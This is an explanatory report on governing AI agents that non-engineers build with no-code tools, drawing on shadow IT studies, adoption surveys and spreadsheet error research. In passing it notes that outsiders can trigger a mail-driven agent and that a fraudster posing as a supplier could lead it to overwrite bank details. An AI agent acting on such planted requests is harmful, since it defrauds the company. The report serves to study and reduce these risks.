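# Governing no-code agent builders: risks and oversight of AI agents made by non-engineers

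## What no-code agent builders are and who uses them

A no-code agent builder is a product for creating AI agents by writing instructions in plain language and picking options from menus, without writing code. An agent here is a language model set up to pursue a task by choosing and using tools. It can search a mailbox, open a customer's record, change a field or send a reply. The employee who builds the agent is its maker. Vendors pitch these products to people who know a job well but do not program, and the industry calls such makers "citizen developers".

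Most organizations have a central team of IT, security and risk staff who are responsible for their systems. New software used to go through that team, if only because somebody had to write it. With a no-code agent builder, an employee can connect a language model to company mail and records in an afternoon, without a programmer. This creates a governance problem, because whether anyone else reviews the agent before it is used depends on the organization's settings and habits.

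### Building an agent, step by step

A purchasing clerk might spend part of every morning on a shared inbox, where suppliers write with a new phone number, a new sales contact or, sometimes, a new bank account. For each message, the clerk finds the supplier in the company's database, changes the details and writes back. The work is dull, so the clerk decides to hand it to an agent.

The clerk first types instructions into a text box: when a supplier reports a change of contact or bank details, find the supplier, update the record and confirm politely. These instructions serve the same purpose as source code in an ordinary program.

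The clerk then uploads knowledge files, in this case the purchasing handbook and a spreadsheet of supplier names and account numbers. The platform does not retrain the model on these files but searches them each time the agent runs, and gives the model the passages that match the current message along with the instructions. An outdated handbook therefore stays in use until someone replaces it.

Then the clerk picks a trigger, the event that starts the agent automatically. Without one, the agent would run only when a colleague typed a request in a chat window. The clerk chooses new mail in the supplier inbox, so anyone who knows the address can start the agent, including people outside the company. Security researchers have attacked no-code agents this way.

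The agent needs connectors to reach the mail and the database. A connector is a ready-made link that lets an agent read from or write to another system. It usually comes as a menu of actions, each with a short description. The clerk selects the actions for looking up a supplier, updating a supplier's record and sending a reply.

Each connector needs an account to log in with. The simplest option is for the clerk to sign in with an ordinary work account and for the platform to keep the connection open. The agent then holds the clerk's credentials for the supplier database, which probably allow much more than correcting phone numbers. Some builders offer alternatives, such as asking each user to sign in or giving the agent its own account, but these take more work to set up.

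Finally, the clerk tries a message or two in the test window, publishes the agent and shares it with the purchasing department by choosing the department's name from a list.

When an email arrives, the platform combines the instructions, the matching handbook passages, the message and the list of available actions into one text for the model. The model then requests an action, such as looking up the supplier's name. The platform does the lookup under the clerk's sign-in and returns the record to the model, which may next request to overwrite the bank account number. This loop repeats until the model writes a reply to the supplier. The clerk's instructions don't cover two suppliers with nearly the same name, or a change of bank sent from an address the company has never seen. The agent will still act in those cases, and it may act differently each time.

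### What sets it apart from other software

A plain chatbot could have drafted the clerk's replies, but the clerk would still have had to copy them into the mail program and edit the database by hand, so the chatbot's mistakes could have reached the company's records only if the clerk entered them.

Office workers have for years built fixed automation that acts on records, using rules such as "if a message has an invoice attached, save the attachment in this folder". The maker sets every branch in advance, and a message that fits no rule is not processed, which is inconvenient but predictable. The clerk's agent has no branches to inspect, because the model chooses the next action based on the wording of the message.

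An agent written by engineers may run on the same model and go through the same loop. The difference is mostly in how people change and release it. Engineers tend to keep the agent's code and instructions in a shared repository that records every change, try new versions on test data, and need a colleague's approval before release. The clerk types instructions into a text box and can press the publish button without any of these steps.

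### Three degrees of autonomy

The harm an agent can do depends largely on how much it is allowed to do alone. If the clerk's agent can only draft, it writes the reply and the proposed change to the record, and the clerk sends the reply and makes the change. If it acts after approval, it shows the clerk the proposed change and writes it to the database once the clerk approves. If it acts unattended, it changes the supplier's bank account on file without the clerk reviewing the change first.

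These degrees apply to individual actions more than to whole agents. The clerk could let the agent correct phone numbers unattended but insist on approving every change of bank details. Large firms already divide purchasing work in a similar way. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) describes an agent at the consulting firm EY that handles low-cost, low-risk purchases from requisition through negotiation to the purchase order. People validate the results and take over hard cases. The agent had supported more than 200 transactions since a pilot in October 2025, and EY expected 1,500 over the following year.

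Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* sorts agents more coarsely, into assistive agents, which respond to a user's prompts, and autonomous agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement. An assistive agent may still write to a database as soon as a user asks, so the label alone is not enough to tell whether anyone approves the change. Microsoft's products are also moving toward unattended work. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) described its Copilot assistant as evolving from chat, to a product called Cowork that completes multi-step tasks, to "Autopilots", autonomous agents that run for long periods.

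### The checks a maker can skip

If the clerk had asked the central team for this system, it would have gone through some form of software review. *SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), a technical report on software development with AI agents, lists typical conditions for moving a project from one phase to the next: signed requirements, a response to every top-priority risk, passing automated tests and policy checks, passing acceptance tests, and a verified plan for running the system and rolling it back. For the supplier agent, these conditions amount to five checks.

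| Check | What a reviewer would ask | Where the clerk can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Does the agent need to change every field for every supplier? Whose account does it use? | Credentials: the clerk signs in, and the clerk's full rights come along |
| Misuse | What happens when a fraudster writes in a supplier's name with a new bank account? | Trigger and instructions: any incoming mail starts the agent, and the clerk need not write a rule for verifying the sender |
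| Testing | Has anyone tried similar names, forwarded threads and half-complete requests? | Sharing: the clerk can publish after one trial message, or none |
| Change control | Who approves a new version, and can the company return to the old one? | Instructions and knowledge files: the clerk can rewrite either one alone |
| Support | Who repairs the agent when it fails, and who takes over when the clerk changes jobs? | Sharing: colleagues start to rely on the agent before it has a second owner |

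A company can close some of these gaps through the platform's settings, and many makers are careful. But the clerk can create a working agent by entering a sign-in, a trigger and a list of users in the builder, even if no one has thought about fraud.

Experience at Vercel, a company that hosts web software, suggests that good intentions do not make up for a lack of security knowledge. Anthony (2026), in *Data agents push Vercel to govern citizen developers*, reports that Vercel encouraged every team to build with AI and learned that non-engineers often did not understand authentication and permissions. Jeanne Grosser, its chief operating officer, also described people giving outside parties keys to company systems in order to connect an app. Vercel sells products that address both problems, and its employees were building other apps as well as agents. Still, people who have never had to manage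 access to software can be expected to make these mistakes.

### How many agents, and whose

The most quoted measure of adoption comes from Microsoft's security report *Cyber Pulse*, which found active agents built with the company's low-code and no-code tools in more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies. (Low-code tools are mostly visual but allow some scripting.) The figure is based on data Microsoft's own products collected in the last 28 days of November 2025. On its April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) put the share at nearly 90%.

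Both numbers show that almost all large American companies have some of these agents, but they show little else. For the November figure, Microsoft counted an agent as active if it was in production and had at least one exchange with a user, or one autonomous run, in 28 days. A company where one employee used one agent once therefore counts the same as a company that runs ten thousand. Because assistive and autonomous agents both qualify, the share doesn't show how many act unattended. It also doesn't show who built them, because the data identify only the tool, Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, and professional developers use those too. Microsoft said in a press summary that non-technical employees created many of the agents, which is plausible, but its published method doesn't measure makers' jobs. The count also excludes agents made with other vendors' builders.

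In one earlier fiscal year, Microsoft customers made three million agents with SharePoint and Copilot Studio, according to the trade outlet Cloud Wars. Agent 365, a Microsoft product for registering and managing agents, launched in May 2026 and held nearly 40 million of them by late July. Duprey (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*, puts the count at over 50 million at the end of October, up more than 30% in a quarter. Not all of these are no-code agents. Agent 365 manages both Microsoft and non-Microsoft agents, according to Microsoft's (2026) guide to the product, and engineers wrote some of them. Part of the growth may also come from companies registering agents they already had.

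Evidence about the people who make agents comes from surveys and individual cases. In a 2025 survey cited in Forrester's *Velocity IS The ****ing Strategy*, 89% of software development executives said their firm had a citizen developer strategy or was planning one. The figure does not separate the two groups. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026) classes 16% of respondents as advanced users, who run agents for multi-step workflows and build systems of several agents. All 20,000 people in that survey already used AI at work, so the share among all employees must be lower. The survey's definition of an advanced user also does not depend on whether the person wrote code.

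Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer in Washington and Alaska, set out to let employees create their own agents and now has more than 900, according to Microsoft. One of them processes contract exhibits in about three minutes, a job that took 30 to 45 minutes by hand. At Kantar, a marketing data firm, the people who answer staff questions about human resources are helping to build a system of about ten agents to answer them. The makers Forrester describes include a strategist at a law firm, who built an application for reviewing private-equity contracts, and a railroad mechanic, who wrote a mobile app that analyzes photographs of railcars and starts repair orders. US Defense Department staff have also built agents. In many organizations, some employees build them without approval.

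There is a serious case for letting non-engineers build agents. Forrester argues that companies will find out where AI is valuable only by trying hundreds or thousands of narrow applications, most of which will fail, and that the people who know the work are best able to direct and judge those trials. One maker it interviewed said the advantage was being able to build a feature without first explaining it to five other people. That seems right, but it creates a problem for governance, because one or two of those people might have asked about the bank account. The railroad's data scientists are now refining the mechanic's work and extending it to video from the rail yards, but they got involved only after the tool had proved useful.

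### The products, and a line that is fading

Microsoft's main builder in late 2026 is Copilot Studio, with the simpler Agent Builder for makers who work inside Copilot. Salesforce, ServiceNow and Google sell builders for their own business software, and Zapier started with fixed automation and later added agents. Other products fit the category less clearly. On November 17, Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Cowork was now generally available in Copilot's new Home screen, that Autopilot was beginning to reach early customers, and that a product named Code would follow within weeks. Microsoft also released Copilot Managed Runtime, which hosts and manages apps. An employee who describes a chore to an assistant may end up with an agent, a program or both, and may not know or care which.

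Nguyen and Nguyen argue that this makes the old categories obsolete. Professional code, low-code and no-code differed in who wrote the software and how much skill it took. They propose a fourth category, "AI-code", for any code or configuration that an AI model generates, whatever tool the person used to ask for it. An engineer with a coding agent, a product manager using the app generator Lovable and an analyst in Copilot Studio all produce AI-code, and Nguyen and Nguyen consider the governance risk structurally identical in each case, for three reasons. First, the model that writes the code cannot be held accountable for it, so responsibility falls on whoever prompted or approved it, roles that most organizations have not defined. Second, a person without programming skill can now produce software as powerful as a professional's. Third, any tool can produce any kind of software, so auditors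 can no longer sort software by its origin unless the tools record it.

The point about skill is hard to dispute. Anthony reports that Grosser's own team at Vercel built a new front end for the company's Salesforce system that 400 employees use every day. But calling the risk identical goes too far. An engineer's AI-written code normally goes into a repository, where tests run and a colleague has to approve it, while the clerk's agent gets no such checks unless the company has arranged them. Nguyen and Nguyen themselves ask who specified AI-written code, who reviewed it and who approved its release. The clerk specified and approved the supplier agent, and nobody reviewed it.

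The new category also hides a difference between agents and generated code. Once a model has written an ordinary program, the code stays the same, so a reviewer can read and test it before anyone relies on it. The clerk's agent chooses its actions anew for each email, so even a careful review before release can check only a sample of what it will do.

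## Shadow IT and unreviewed agents on approved platforms

Office workers were building their own systems long before they had language models. When desktop computers and spreadsheets reached their departments in the early 1980s, staff began writing small applications for themselves. Researchers called this end-user computing, and Alavi and Weiss published an article on managing its risks in 1985. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) say that shadow IT, the technology employees use without the IT department's approval, is just as old. Forty years later, the worry is still largely that a department will come to rely on a system that nobody outside it has examined.

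Research on shadow IT explains much about why employees build things without asking and how organizations respond when they find out. It applies less well when the employee uses a builder that the company has bought and enabled, as the purchasing clerk probably would.

### Hidden systems and open ones

Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 works from 2000 to 2018. They define shadow IT as software, hardware or services that a business department creates or uses covertly, without the IT department's agreement or knowledge. Business-managed IT is also run by the business department, but the IT department knows about it and has either agreed to the arrangement or shares the work. For example, a customer database that a sales team builds without telling the IT department is shadow IT, but it becomes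 business-managed IT if the IT department knows about it and agrees that sales should run it.

Both kinds have the same causes, which Klotz and colleagues sort into enablers, motivators and missing barriers. Enablers let a department act alone. Technology gets easier to use (the review already mentions low-code platforms), and employees know more about it. Motivators give a department reasons to act alone. The two most common in the literature are official systems that fall short and IT departments that don't understand the work, each appearing in 41% of the works. Slow responses from IT appear in 21%. These percentages show how often researchers wrote about a cause, which may differ from how often it occurs in practice.

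Missing barriers mostly concern policy. In one study that the review cites, four of nine organizations had no IT policy covering shadow IT. In another, 80% of the employees who broke IT standards did not know they were doing so. This suggests that many agent makers who skip a review do not know one is expected.

A third of the works report productivity gains and a quarter report innovation. Employees at one company, for example, built a web platform that combined construction drawings, order scheduling and price calculation for its sales representatives. Security and privacy risks also appear in a third of the works, followed by poor integration with official systems, duplicated effort and loss of control. Some systems depend on the one or two people who wrote them, and fail when those people leave. Makers may also see less danger than the central team does. In one set of interviews, all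 ten IT managers mentioned security threats, but only four of ten business managers were concerned about them.

A department gets the benefits of a system whether or not the IT department knows about it, but many of the risks are easier to reduce once IT knows. Klotz and colleagues divide controls by whether IT knows about the system. An IT department can address unknown systems by writing policies, training staff, fixing the shortcomings that drive people to build their own tools, and monitoring its network and computers. Once it knows about a system, it can rate how critical the system is, shut it down, take it over, leave it with the business department, or share responsibility for it. In a shared arrangement, IT might provide the platform and check security while the business department designs the application.

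### What organizations do with the systems they find

Discovering a shadow system does little to determine what happens to it next. Researchers conducted 35 interviews, mostly in 2015 and 2016, about 27 shadow systems at organizations headquartered in Germany or Switzerland. They found four different outcomes after discovery, which often followed a reorganization, a large IT project or a breakdown in the system itself.

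| Outcome | Systems | State of the system | Usual circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-out, with nothing in its place | 4 | Technical flaws, plus organizational ones such as dependence on one person or supplier | Narrow use, unimportant task, lax IT policies, distrust between the department and IT |
| Replacement by a new system | 11 | Technical flaws, plus organizational ones such as dependence on one person or supplier | Narrow use, but a task the organization needed; occurred both with and without trust |
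| Takeover by IT | 4 | Worked well | Wide use, important task, strict IT policies, distrust |
| Continued business management | 8 | Worked well | Important task, lax IT policies, distrust; use could be wide or narrow |

The circumstances describe 22 of the systems. The other five reached the same outcomes under combinations that occurred only once each.

In a typical phase-out, a recycling firm dropped its system for routing trucks. A subsidiary had hired a consultant to build it, the software contractor went bankrupt, and the technology was soon out of date. The firm was planning a much larger system and did not think the task important enough for an interim replacement. At an IT services company, the data in a homemade planning database was so chaotic that it caused serious planning errors. The company brought the database's creator into the project to replace it, and the creator was then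 willing to share what they knew. A bank's IT department took over a market data system that worked well and had many users, because bank policy was to centralize such systems. A reinsurance company left a disaster simulation with the business unit that had built it, because its IT department lacked the skills to maintain it.

Whether a system survived depended mainly on its quality, and IT policy strongly influenced who ran it afterwards. The researchers defined quality as a sound technical basis, a good fit with the task and independence from particular people or suppliers. Security was a factor mainly where strict policies required it. The clerk's supplier agent could do well under this definition of quality because it might update records reliably and have two colleagues who know how to maintain it, but it could still have far more access to the supplier database than it needs. An organization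 that finds such an agent and decides to keep it still has to review it.

The patterns are best treated as hypotheses, because most of the accounts came from a single person, some patterns rest on two or three systems, and the researchers could study only systems that people were willing to discuss. Canale and Soulis also use the study to argue that none of the four outcomes is available to an organization that has not found the system, which is hard to dispute.

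### Where the two definitions stop working

Suppose the clerk builds the supplier agent with an outside AI service, using a personal account, and forwards the company's supplier mail to it. This is plainly shadow IT. The central team doesn't know about the agent or the account, has no right to log in, and cannot turn either off.

The agent is business-managed IT if the purchasing department runs it with the central team's knowledge and agreement. Klotz and colleagues consider this arrangement reasonable for systems of limited scope, or where running the system takes knowledge that only the department has. The central team's agreement doesn't mean that anyone has checked the agent. The team may have recorded its name and owner without reading its instructions, but it knows whom to call and can insist on a review.

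Now suppose the central team has licensed an agent builder, enabled it for all staff and encouraged people to try it. The clerk builds the supplier agent there, shares it with the purchasing department and doesn't tell IT, because the process doesn't require it. The team knows the platform well but doesn't know that this agent exists.

This is arguably shadow IT, since the IT department is unaware of the agent and Klotz and colleagues allow for shadow IT that runs on official infrastructure. *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, a 2026 paper on critical infrastructure, uses the newer term "shadow AI" in a similarly broad way, to include AI features inside company platforms along with consumer tools and personal accounts. But Klotz and colleagues also describe shadow IT as something people hide and do outside any arrangement with IT, whereas the clerk hid nothing and used an approved product for its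 advertised purpose.

Business-managed IT fits no better. Klotz and colleagues count providing a platform as one way for an IT department to share in governing a system, but they mean a system the department knows about. Here, the central team has never agreed that purchasing should run an agent that can change bank details. Both definitions depend on a system being either known or unknown as a whole. Spreadsheets already fit this poorly, because companies approved Excel without knowing what was in every workbook, but an ordinary workbook doesn't answer email from strangers as an agent can.

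If the central team treats the clerk's agent as ordinary shadow IT, the team may overlook controls that it has only because it runs the platform. It can change settings for every agent, including those it doesn't know about, and the platform may hold records that help the team find them. Calling the agent business-managed is a worse mistake, because people will assume that somebody has judged the risk. It is safer to describe the agent accurately, as an unreviewed agent on an approved platform.

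Approving one configuration of an agent gives little assurance about later ones. Suppose the central team approved the supplier agent when it could only look up suppliers and correct phone numbers. Two months later, suppliers keep writing to ask when the company will pay their invoices, so the clerk adds a connector to the accounting system. The clerk has a good reason, and the change takes a few minutes. The central team still lists the agent as approved but doesn't know that it can now read payment data. Klotz and colleagues describe covert systems that become overt when someone identifies them. This agent has moved partly in the other direction, although the clerk has again hidden nothing.

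### Who was asked about unapproved agents

The best-known figure on unapproved agents comes from Microsoft, which reported in February 2026 that 29% of employees had turned to unsanctioned AI agents for work. On another page, Microsoft writes that 29% of employees "report using" such agents.

The 29% figure comes from a survey of data security leaders, not employees. According to the method note in Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, 1,725 of these leaders answered online in July and August 2025. Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), the main publication from that survey, describes them as chief information security officers and other senior decision-makers at companies with at least 500 employees, in ten countries. It includes neither the 29% figure nor the question behind it. Most likely, the leaders estimated what their employees were doing. The publication does report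 that 38% of the leaders were concerned about employees using agents without proper approval or human oversight.

Such leaders might not know. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these, 68% were highly confident that they could see their organization's agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organization used, while 52% of employees admitted using AI tools without approval. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 enterprise leaders, found that 21.1% of organizations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity at all.

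Vendors had an interest in all of these results. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write its questions. AvePoint, which sells data governance software, commissioned Osterman's, and Okta sells identity and access management products. The numbers may still be accurate, but the questions tend to produce large ones, because an organization that found one forgotten test agent counts toward the 82% just as much as one that found thousands. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which gives a rough idea of scale, 54% of organizations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents.

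When the 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey asked where unknown agents turn up, respondents most often named internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and language model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Business software with built-in automation was named by 40%. Companies buy and approve many such products, so unreviewed agents on approved platforms are probably common, although the survey did not count them separately.

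Some surveys have asked employees about AI tools in general. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents, commissioned an April 2026 survey of 1,250 office professionals outside IT, all at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Among those who had used AI for work, 66% had used tools they believed company policy did not allow. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Most of this use could be people pasting text into a chatbot rather than building agents.

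Asking employees about agents might not produce a better number. In Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), 13% of workers said they had built AI automations, but fewer than 10% could explain even roughly what an agent is. There is good evidence that unapproved use of AI is common and that security teams keep finding agents they did not know about, but nobody has a reliable figure for the share of employees who build or use unapproved agents.

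Older claims about hidden technology also need careful reading. Canale and Soulis present the claim that chief information officers vastly underestimate shadow IT as a conclusion of the 2019 review. In the review, the claim is a remark in the introduction, sourced to a trade magazine article. It may well be true, but it is not based on the 107 works reviewed.

### Do bans push use out of sight?

Companies have understandable reasons for banning AI tools. Samsung did so in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. The usual objection to bans is that employees keep using the tools in secret, which leaves the company less safe because it can no longer see how they use them.

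Much of the published support for this objection is opinion. *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* (Goyal, 2026), for example, is a commentary on the technology site TechRadar. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* advises companies to offer secure alternatives and block unauthorized apps. That advice is sensible enough, but Microsoft sells the alternatives.

The best measurements come from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for several weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional software developers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed a significant rise in the use of tools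 to bypass the block. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. Searches for "VPN", another tool for bypassing such a block, rose during the ban and then returned to their earlier level.

The block reduced use for a time, and many people evaded it. The implications for a company are less clear, because the data on searches and Tor cover the Italian public, who did not risk their jobs by getting around the block. An employer can discipline people and monitor its own computers, but it has no control over employees' personal phones.

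Evidence from workplaces is thinner. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom had employers that banned generative AI. Some of the eight admitted using it in secret, and three participants described using it on a personal laptop but not on company devices. Critics of bans predict this kind of hidden use. But eight people is a very small sample, and they had an unusually strong motive to use AI because giving it up could leave them slower than their sighted colleagues. The interviews also can't show how much they would have used it without a ban.

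In PagerDuty's survey, 30% of those who had used AI for work said they would hide it because company policies were restrictive, and 39% of respondents said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk being told no. Both figures reflect what people say they would do. Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves risk about as high as taking no special measures. Such a model can show that the argument is coherent, but its result depends on its assumptions about evasion.

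Klotz and colleagues take a more moderate position. They consider a complete ban on shadow IT unreasonable because it gives up the benefits and harms motivation, but they accept that strict prohibition may be right for critical processes and highly regulated businesses. They also cite research in which people who used shadow systems rated the official system just as useful as people who did not. The researchers doubted that improving the official system would stop people from using shadow systems. Consistent with this, 44% of PagerDuty's respondents had used AI to work around the limits of tools their company had approved.

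The evidence that bans lead to some hidden use is fairly strong, but there is much less evidence that they make organizations less secure overall. None of these studies compares security incidents at companies with and without a ban, and none concerns a ban on building agents. An agent is also harder to hide than a chatbot. Anyone can paste a paragraph into a chatbot on a phone, but the clerk's agent needs continuing access to a mailbox and a supplier database. A ban might stop the agent if the company controls which outside products can connect to those systems. Otherwise, the clerk could connect an outside service, and the central team would lose even the records it had on the approved platform. The second possibility is realistic, since employees at Vercel gave outside parties keys to company systems just to get an app working.

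## Error rates: what spreadsheet research implies for agents

Spreadsheets are the best-studied software built by people who do not program. Since the 1980s, researchers have watched people build spreadsheets in laboratories and have inspected spreadsheets in actual use cell by cell. They know roughly how often builders make mistakes, how many of those mistakes a checker finds, and how confident builders are in the result. Nobody has comparable figures for agents that employees build, so the spreadsheet evidence is a sensible place to start, although agents differ from spreadsheets in ways that affect the numbers.

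### Small error rates and long calculations

Raymond Panko, a business professor at the University of Hawaii, has collected this research for decades. His 2016 paper, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, summarizes 14 laboratory experiments in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets. On average, 3.9% of their cells contained an error. Programmers make errors at a similar rate before they test their work. In four large collections of code inspections in industry, inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. Panko attributes both rates to ordinary human fallibility, since people get 1% to 5% of simple but non-trivial actions wrong in many kinds of work.

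A rate of a few percent matters more when one cell depends on another. Suppose each cell has a probability *e* of being wrong, and the final figure depends on *n* cells. All *n* cells are correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one error among them is:

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 2%, the chance of an error is about 40% for 25 cells and 87% for 100.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one cell doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (Bradley and McDaid, 2009) points out that copied formulas break this assumption, because each copy inherits any mistake in the original. It therefore counts only unique formulas. Errors may also cluster in the work of hurried or careless builders. If so, the same average error rate means fewer spreadsheets with errors but more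 errors in each, and the formula overstates how many spreadsheets contain one. The formula also assumes that every error makes the result wrong, but some errors don't change it.

Working spreadsheets still seem to support the prediction. Panko lists 85 that auditors and other inspectors examined intensively, usually for several days each. The inspectors found errors in 94% of them.

### How many of the errors matter

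Powell, Baker and Lawson of Dartmouth College doubted that figure in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (2008). They examined an earlier version of Panko's list, which held the same 85 spreadsheets and three more. Three of its seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no information about what counted as an error. One source supplied 30 of the spreadsheets, and its auditors had raised "issues" with first drafts, which the builders then revised six times on average. Without those 30, the share of spreadsheets with errors in Panko's list falls only to about 91%. The objection matters more for Panko's earlier estimate that 5.2% of cells in working spreadsheets are wrong, because the same source supplied 70% of the spreadsheets used for it.

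The Dartmouth group also ran its own audits. In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008), trained students and recent graduates inspected 50 working spreadsheets using auditing software. They found errors in 47 of the spreadsheets and in 1.79% of 270,722 formulas. Even this lower rate depends on how one counts errors. The 4,855 faulty cells came from only 483 separate mistakes, which builders had copied into ten cells on average. In over 2,000 of those cells, the fault was a number typed directly into a formula, which is bad practice because the number may go out of date, but the current result can be correct. Bradley and McDaid report that the rate drops to 0.87% when only wrong results count.

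These audits probably missed some errors. They averaged 3.25 hours per spreadsheet, and *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) argues that such a method may overlook the human mistakes that software cannot find. The auditors also couldn't ask anyone what a formula was meant to do.

*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) dealt with that problem by discussing each possible error with the person who had built the spreadsheet. The researchers found 381 possible errors in 25 spreadsheets from volunteers at five organizations, and confirmed 117 of them. Of these, 47 had no effect on any number, often because the wrong cell happened to hold the same value as the right one. Most of the others changed a result by less than 10%, but the largest changed one by more than $110 million. Nine spreadsheets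 had no errors, and 11 had at least one that changed a result.

The study asked for spreadsheets that their builders understood well, so the sample may be better than average. Even so, 11 out of 25 is a more useful figure for a manager than 94%, because it counts only the spreadsheets that produced a wrong number. A spreadsheet's importance did not predict its quality. One that scheduled nurses and doctors, where an error would have put somebody on two shifts in a row, was nearly perfect. Others that calculated tax liabilities in the billions at a large financial firm were error-prone and hard to understand.

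### Confidence without feedback

Builders are poor judges of their own accuracy. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2003) asked 35 students, each working alone, to turn a paragraph about a small company into a two-year income forecast. On average, they estimated an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% had made one. When Panko later showed one class these results and asked who thought they had one of the few correct spreadsheets, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

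Professionals, like students, overrate their own accuracy. In a 1987 experiment that Panko describes, nine highly experienced developers each built three spreadsheets. All nine made at least one error, yet on average they were "quite confident" in their accuracy.

Panko attributes this overconfidence to a lack of feedback. Expert bridge players judge their own chances well because they see the outcome of every hand and analyze it. Blackjack dealers, who have no reason to study the hands they deal, are no better at judging blackjack than anyone else. Most spreadsheet builders are like the dealers. They finish sooner if they skip a test, and they seldom learn what it would have found. Catching a few mistakes can make them more overconfident, because it suggests that they catch them all. In a second experiment, Panko told some builders beforehand how many earlier participants had got the task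 wrong. The warning reduced overconfidence and errors, but only modestly.

### Experience, colleagues and testing

The evidence that inexperience causes most of these errors is weak, so restricting building to experienced people may not prevent them. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) describes an experiment that gave the same simple task to undergraduates, business students with little experience of building spreadsheets, and business students with at least 250 hours of it. Errors appeared in 35%, 35% and 24% of their spreadsheets, and the differences were not statistically significant. However, the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In a later summary, Panko reports that novices typically make about twice as many errors as experienced people, and that the improvement levels off after around six months.

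By the formula above, halving the error rate from 2% to 1% lowers the chance of an error among 100 cells from 87% to 63%, so most of the spreadsheets would still contain errors.

Working with colleagues may help more. When Panko had students build the income forecast in groups of three, 27% of the groups made an error, compared with 86% of students working alone. An earlier experiment found a smaller benefit, with errors in 64% of spreadsheets built by groups of four and 79% of those built by individuals.

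Testing is the clearest difference between spreadsheets and professional software. Programmers start with error rates similar to those of spreadsheet builders, but software projects spend about a third of their effort on testing and correction, and Panko (2000) puts the remaining errors at 0.1% to 0.3% of lines. Most of the builders in the Dartmouth study of 25 spreadsheets did no testing as such. Panko recalls that when he asked developers who felt they had tested thoroughly whether they had spent 20% to 40% of their time on it, they typically replied that this would be crazy.

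| Error rate per step | Chance of an error in 25 steps | Chance of an error in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9%: average in spreadsheet experiments | 63% | 98% |
| 2%: the example above | 40% | 87% |
| 0.87%: wrong results in the audits of 50 spreadsheets | 20% | 58% |
| 0.2%: lines of software after testing | 5% | 18% |

The comparison is rough because a line of code and a spreadsheet cell are different units. It still suggests that a company deciding whether to trust a system should give more weight to who tested it and how than to the builder's job title.

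A quick look by one colleague is a weak test. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people inspecting spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. In one of them, none of the experienced developers found all 14 planted errors. In another of Panko's experiments, individuals caught 63% of errors and teams of three caught 83%.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help people find errors. The Dartmouth group cites an experiment in which people with accounting expertise found more of the planted errors, while people with spreadsheet expertise found errors faster. That is a reason to let makers build agents for work they know. If the purchasing clerk checks the agent's work, the clerk may be better than a programmer at noticing that it has misread a supplier's request.

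### What carries over to the supplier agent

Omissions are the closest match to the clerk's mistake, which was leaving out any rule for similar supplier names or for new bank details from an unfamiliar address. In two of Panko's experiments, omissions made up 31% and 53% of all errors. The 53% figure is partly due to a task description that packed several numbers into two sentences, and builders forgot to include some of them. People rarely find omissions when they check, because there is no faulty formula or sentence on the screen to notice.

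Makers may be more likely to leave things out when they write instructions for a model, because they expect it to use common sense. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method: write a short prompt, see what goes wrong, add a sentence and try again. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) studied how non-experts design prompts when models were much weaker. Models have improved since then, but trial and error still reveals only the problems that come up in the examples the maker happens to try. A rule such as "if the bank details change, call the supplier on the number already on file" applies to few messages, so the clerk could try a dozen and never notice that the rule is missing.

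Weak self-checking carries over to agents too. Spreadsheet builders often glance over the results to see if they look reasonable. Panko (2000) calls this a "whiskey cure", after a popular cold remedy that doesn't work. The clerk does the equivalent by reading the agent's reply in the test window. The confirmation looks the same whether the agent changed the right supplier's record or the wrong one, so the clerk has to check the database.

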